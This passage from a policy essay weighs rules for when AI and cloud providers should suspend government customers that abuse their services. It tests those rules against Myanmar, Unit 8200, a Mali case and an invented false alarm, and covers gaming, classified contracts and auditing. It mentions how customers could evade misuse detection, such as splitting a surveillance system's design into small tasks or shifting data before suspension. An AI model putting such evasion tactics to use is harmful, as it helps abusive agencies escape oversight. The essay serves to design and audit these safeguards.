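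The provider acts without an estimate in two situations. If it knows that its service is contributing to grave abuse, it stops that service immediately. If two independent bodies find that a force has deliberately killed more than 100 civilians in the past year because of their group identity, the provider suspends that force's access, even without evidence that the force used the service in the killings.

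### Four test cases

| Customer | When scrutiny would have risen | When a restriction would have followed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's army, on Facebook | 2014 | Between late 2016 and September 2017 | Facebook banned its commander in August 2018 |
| Unit 8200, on Microsoft's cloud | Late 2023 | By 11 August 2025, and perhaps much earlier | Microsoft disabled some services on 25 September 2025 |
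| The consultant in Mali, on Claude | Before the work began | Within five days of the request to bypass court orders | Anthropic banned the account in 2026 |
| An invented police force | Before the alarm | Day 5, lifted on day 12 | A false alarm |

Myanmar was among the Early Warning Project's three highest-risk countries from its first published ranking, so heightened scrutiny would have started in 2014. The rule would then have required Facebook to have reviewers who could read Burmese, and a year later it still had only about four. Meeting that requirement might have helped more than any later ban.

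The army's attacks on Rohingya villages in late 2016 could have triggered the rule on killings already under way, if two independent bodies had established quickly enough what was happening. By September 2017, 11 months before Facebook's ban, hundreds of thousands of people were fleeing, and a provider could hardly have denied that the condition was met. But much of the incitement came from Buddhist nationalists, and suspending the army's accounts would have left theirs open.

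The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, would have put Unit 8200 under emergency scrutiny within weeks. Monthly reviews of contracts and records might then have shown that this intelligence agency was running out of space for audio files. That would justify asking questions but not suspending service, since many customers store audio for harmless reasons.

The Guardian and its partners published much stronger evidence on 6 August 2025. If such a report is 20 times as likely about a unit that is abusing the service as about one that isn't, a 5% starting chance of abuse would rise to 51%, above the threshold for termination. Because the unit had not yet replied, the rule would have required suspension rather than termination by 11 August, 45 days before Microsoft acted. This assumes Microsoft could confirm the story from its own records in five days. Even then, the unit might have moved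 its recordings first, since it reportedly did so within days.

The Malian case is the easiest to judge because the evidence was in the requests. The account belonged to a private subscriber, but he was working for state intelligence, so the full rule would have applied. Mali would have been under heightened scrutiny because two independent bodies had documented abductions by its security services. Anthropic has not published the date of the first request to bypass court orders, so outsiders can't tell whether five days would have been an improvement.

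The false alarm begins when a police force in a high-risk country uploads the names, ethnicities and home villages of 40,000 people from a flooded province and asks the model to match them with photographs from three camps. Because the government has persecuted one of the ethnic groups, an investigator raises the estimated chance that the force is abusing the service from 2% to 29%. The provider suspends the service on day 5.

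The police appeal, explaining that they are tracing missing relatives and use the ethnicity column to choose interpreters. The aid agency that runs the camps confirms this. The provider restores access on day 12, after some families have waited an extra week to find each other. At 29%, the provider should have expected to be wrong in about seven of ten such cases.

The provider could have avoided much of this harm by questioning the police on day 2, when the evidence was already strong enough to justify it. The police might have cleared up the matter before the suspension began. But if the force had been guilty, early questions would have given it three days to copy its results and move elsewhere. The investigator should therefore ask early only when the provider has saved the evidence and the customer could do little extra harm in that time.

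### Gaming the rule

A customer that knows the rule will try to stay below its thresholds. The provider can still publish the percentages, deadlines and decision-makers. A police force that knows suspension starts at 10% still doesn't know which requests would raise the provider's estimate. The list of warning signs should stay secret, though an outside auditor should see it. This arrangement only partly satisfies Kembery and Reed, who want definitions precise enough for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its own policy.

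Customers can also pass access to one another. Turner would require an agency to tell the provider before sharing a model with any agency that the contract doesn't name. Contractors would have to hold anyone they supply to the same standards. His review body would also judge each agency separately, so that an abusive agency could not escape notice by sharing a contract with nine harmless ones. Such terms would make cheating a breach of contract, but the provider would still have to detect it.

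Someone could exploit the rule to get a customer suspended. For example, an army might send a provider forged documents about its enemy, hoping the provider will suspend the enemy's access before an offensive. The requirement for direct evidence makes this harder but not impossible, and a three-day deadline leaves little time to spot a good forgery. If investigators can't establish where a document came from, they should treat it as a reason to monitor the customer and not as direct evidence.

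The provider's own staff may cheat too. An investigator who wants to spare a large customer could estimate the chance of abuse at 9% instead of 10% to avoid triggering the rule. A single 9% estimate wouldn't prove cheating, but an auditor who found many estimates at 8% or 9% and hardly any at 10% or 11% would have good reason to reopen the cases just below 10%.

### Hindsight

The illustrative rule does well on Myanmar, Unit 8200 and Mali partly because those cases shaped it, and it is easy to write a rule that catches three known abusers. The condition about wars abroad, for example, closely fits Unit 8200.

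A fairer test would settle the rule first, then have analysts apply it to old files that show only what the provider knew at the time. Suppose the files cover three known abusers and 30 similar customers that turned out to be innocent. If the analysts suspend all three abusers and 12 of the others, one in five suspensions is correct.

Even that result would overstate the share of correct suspensions, because one in 11 of the test customers was an abuser, and abusers would be rarer among real customers. If one in 100 real customers were an abuser, only about 2.5% of suspensions would be correct at the same error rates. The provider would have to require better evidence before using the rule.

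Forethought recommends searching extensively for unusual cases, including absurd and controversial ones, before anyone relies on a set of rules. For a trigger rule, that would mean inventing hundreds of customers, such as a truth commission that lists victims by ethnicity, and checking how the rule applies to each. This can expose bad conditions in the rule with little effort, but it can't show how common such customers are.

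### Pressure from the top

Turner's experience at Google shows that a proposed rule may never be adopted. He sent his 25-page proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied, Turner writes in Transformer. He also organised a petition that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, according to his blog, turntrout. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it raises doubts about whether a yearly report to staff would restrain executives.

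Under Turner's framework, a contract may proceed if the review body misses its deadline. Under the illustrative rule, a missed deadline leads to suspension instead. This means an overworked team would suspend innocent customers by default. An executive could even understaff the team deliberately, then cite the resulting mistakes as a reason to scrap the rule. The provider should therefore report every step that took effect only because nobody decided in time.

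Some of Turner's protections would strengthen any such rule. Leaders would have to give 30 days' notice before weakening or dissolving the review body, and disclose any breaches they had left unresolved. Employees who asked about a deployment would be told if leaders had approved it over the body's objection, and in that case could refuse to work on it. The chief safety officer in the illustrative rule would also need protection from being fired over a suspension, and a bonus that doesn't depend on sales.

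A government can also put pressure on a provider through contract terms. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration drafts AI contract rules*, the draft rules for civilian contracts would require an irrevocable licence for "all lawful use". A provider that signed such a licence might break its contract by suspending an agency whose conduct was abusive but legal. It would have to negotiate an exception before signing or accept that its trigger rule did not cover that agency.

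### Classified contracts

A trigger is of little use to a provider that has given up the right to act on it, and the Pentagon's agreements differ in how much control providers keep. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner, quoted in Fortune (2026), objects that Google "can't veto usage".

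Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI described its limits to NPR as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". An essay from the Toda Peace Institute points out that the public cannot independently check whether such provisions work, because the deployments are secret.

Turner proposes that two or three members of the review body obtain top-secret clearance. They would read the classified details and tell their colleagues, in unclassified terms, whether the system met the standards. The provider would refuse any contract whose secrecy rules prevented the monitoring or suspension required by the framework. The yearly report would also include the number of reviews that secrecy had restricted.

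The government might insist that even a statement like "this system breaks our standard" is classified. Turner maintains that such judgments belong to the company, but he would excuse an employee from reporting if an outside lawyer confirmed that the employee faced a real legal risk. This exception is fair to the employee, but it lets a government silence the review by threatening prosecution.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are poorly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often require them to delete all data. Forethought would prefer that agencies log their own use of AI and that software flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee. Those bodies would have a better claim than a supplier to judge an elected government. Forethought concedes that legislatures often lack the access and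 staff for this work, and in a dictatorship no such body would be independent.

Under the illustrative rule, the provider can respond to abuse of an air-gapped copy only by refusing to renew the licence. If a licence lasts 12 months and evidence of abuse is equally likely to arrive at any time, the copy will run for an average of six months after the evidence arrives. A three-month licence would reduce that to six weeks, but the customer would have to install a new licence four times a year. Neither licence length helps if nobody outside the secret programme learns of the abuse.

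### Counting false alarms and misses

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total doesn't show how many bans were mistakes. If only 1% were, Anthropic wrongly banned 14,500 accounts. The number of successful appeals would give a minimum for wrongful bans, but many people who are wrongly banned will open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

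A better method is to have auditors who did not work on the original cases re-examine a random sample of restrictions six months later. They should classify each case as confirmed abuse, cleared or unresolved, and publish all three figures, since a provider could otherwise count every unresolved case as a success. They should judge whether the customer was preparing or committing abuse, not whether a massacre followed, since the suspension may have prevented one.

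The auditors can also check the investigators' probability estimates. If investigators gave 40 customers about a 15% chance of abuse, around six should turn out to be abusers. Chance alone could easily produce any number from two to ten, so a provider may need several years of cases before it can tell whether its estimates are too high.

Missed abusers are harder to count, because nobody has a list of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 government customers, the rule left 942 alone, two of which were abusers. An auditor who examined 100 of the 942 at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them. Examining all 942 would be expensive and would intrude on 940 innocent customers.

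Auditors can also start from abuse that other people have uncovered. Whenever a court, a newspaper or a group such as Citizen Lab names an abusive agency, auditors would check whether it was a customer and whether the rule had flagged it. If the rule had missed four out of ten such customers, it would probably be missing a larger share of the abusive customers who haven't been exposed, since journalists tend to find the abuses that leave the most evidence.

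The provider can also test its detection by having employees open accounts under false names and imitate known operations, for instance by splitting the design of a surveillance system into small programming tasks. If investigators found 30 of 50 test accounts, the provider would know that it misses about two in five operations of that kind. The test would not show how often it misses methods the testers had not thought of.

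Whenever the provider discovers abuse it missed, auditors should review the original file. If the file contained the evidence and someone underestimated it, investigators need better training or more time. If the estimate was reasonable but fell just below the threshold, the threshold may be too high, though one terrible case is a poor reason to lower it for everyone. The provider should change thresholds only at a scheduled yearly review, so that nobody can adjust one to protect a particular customer.
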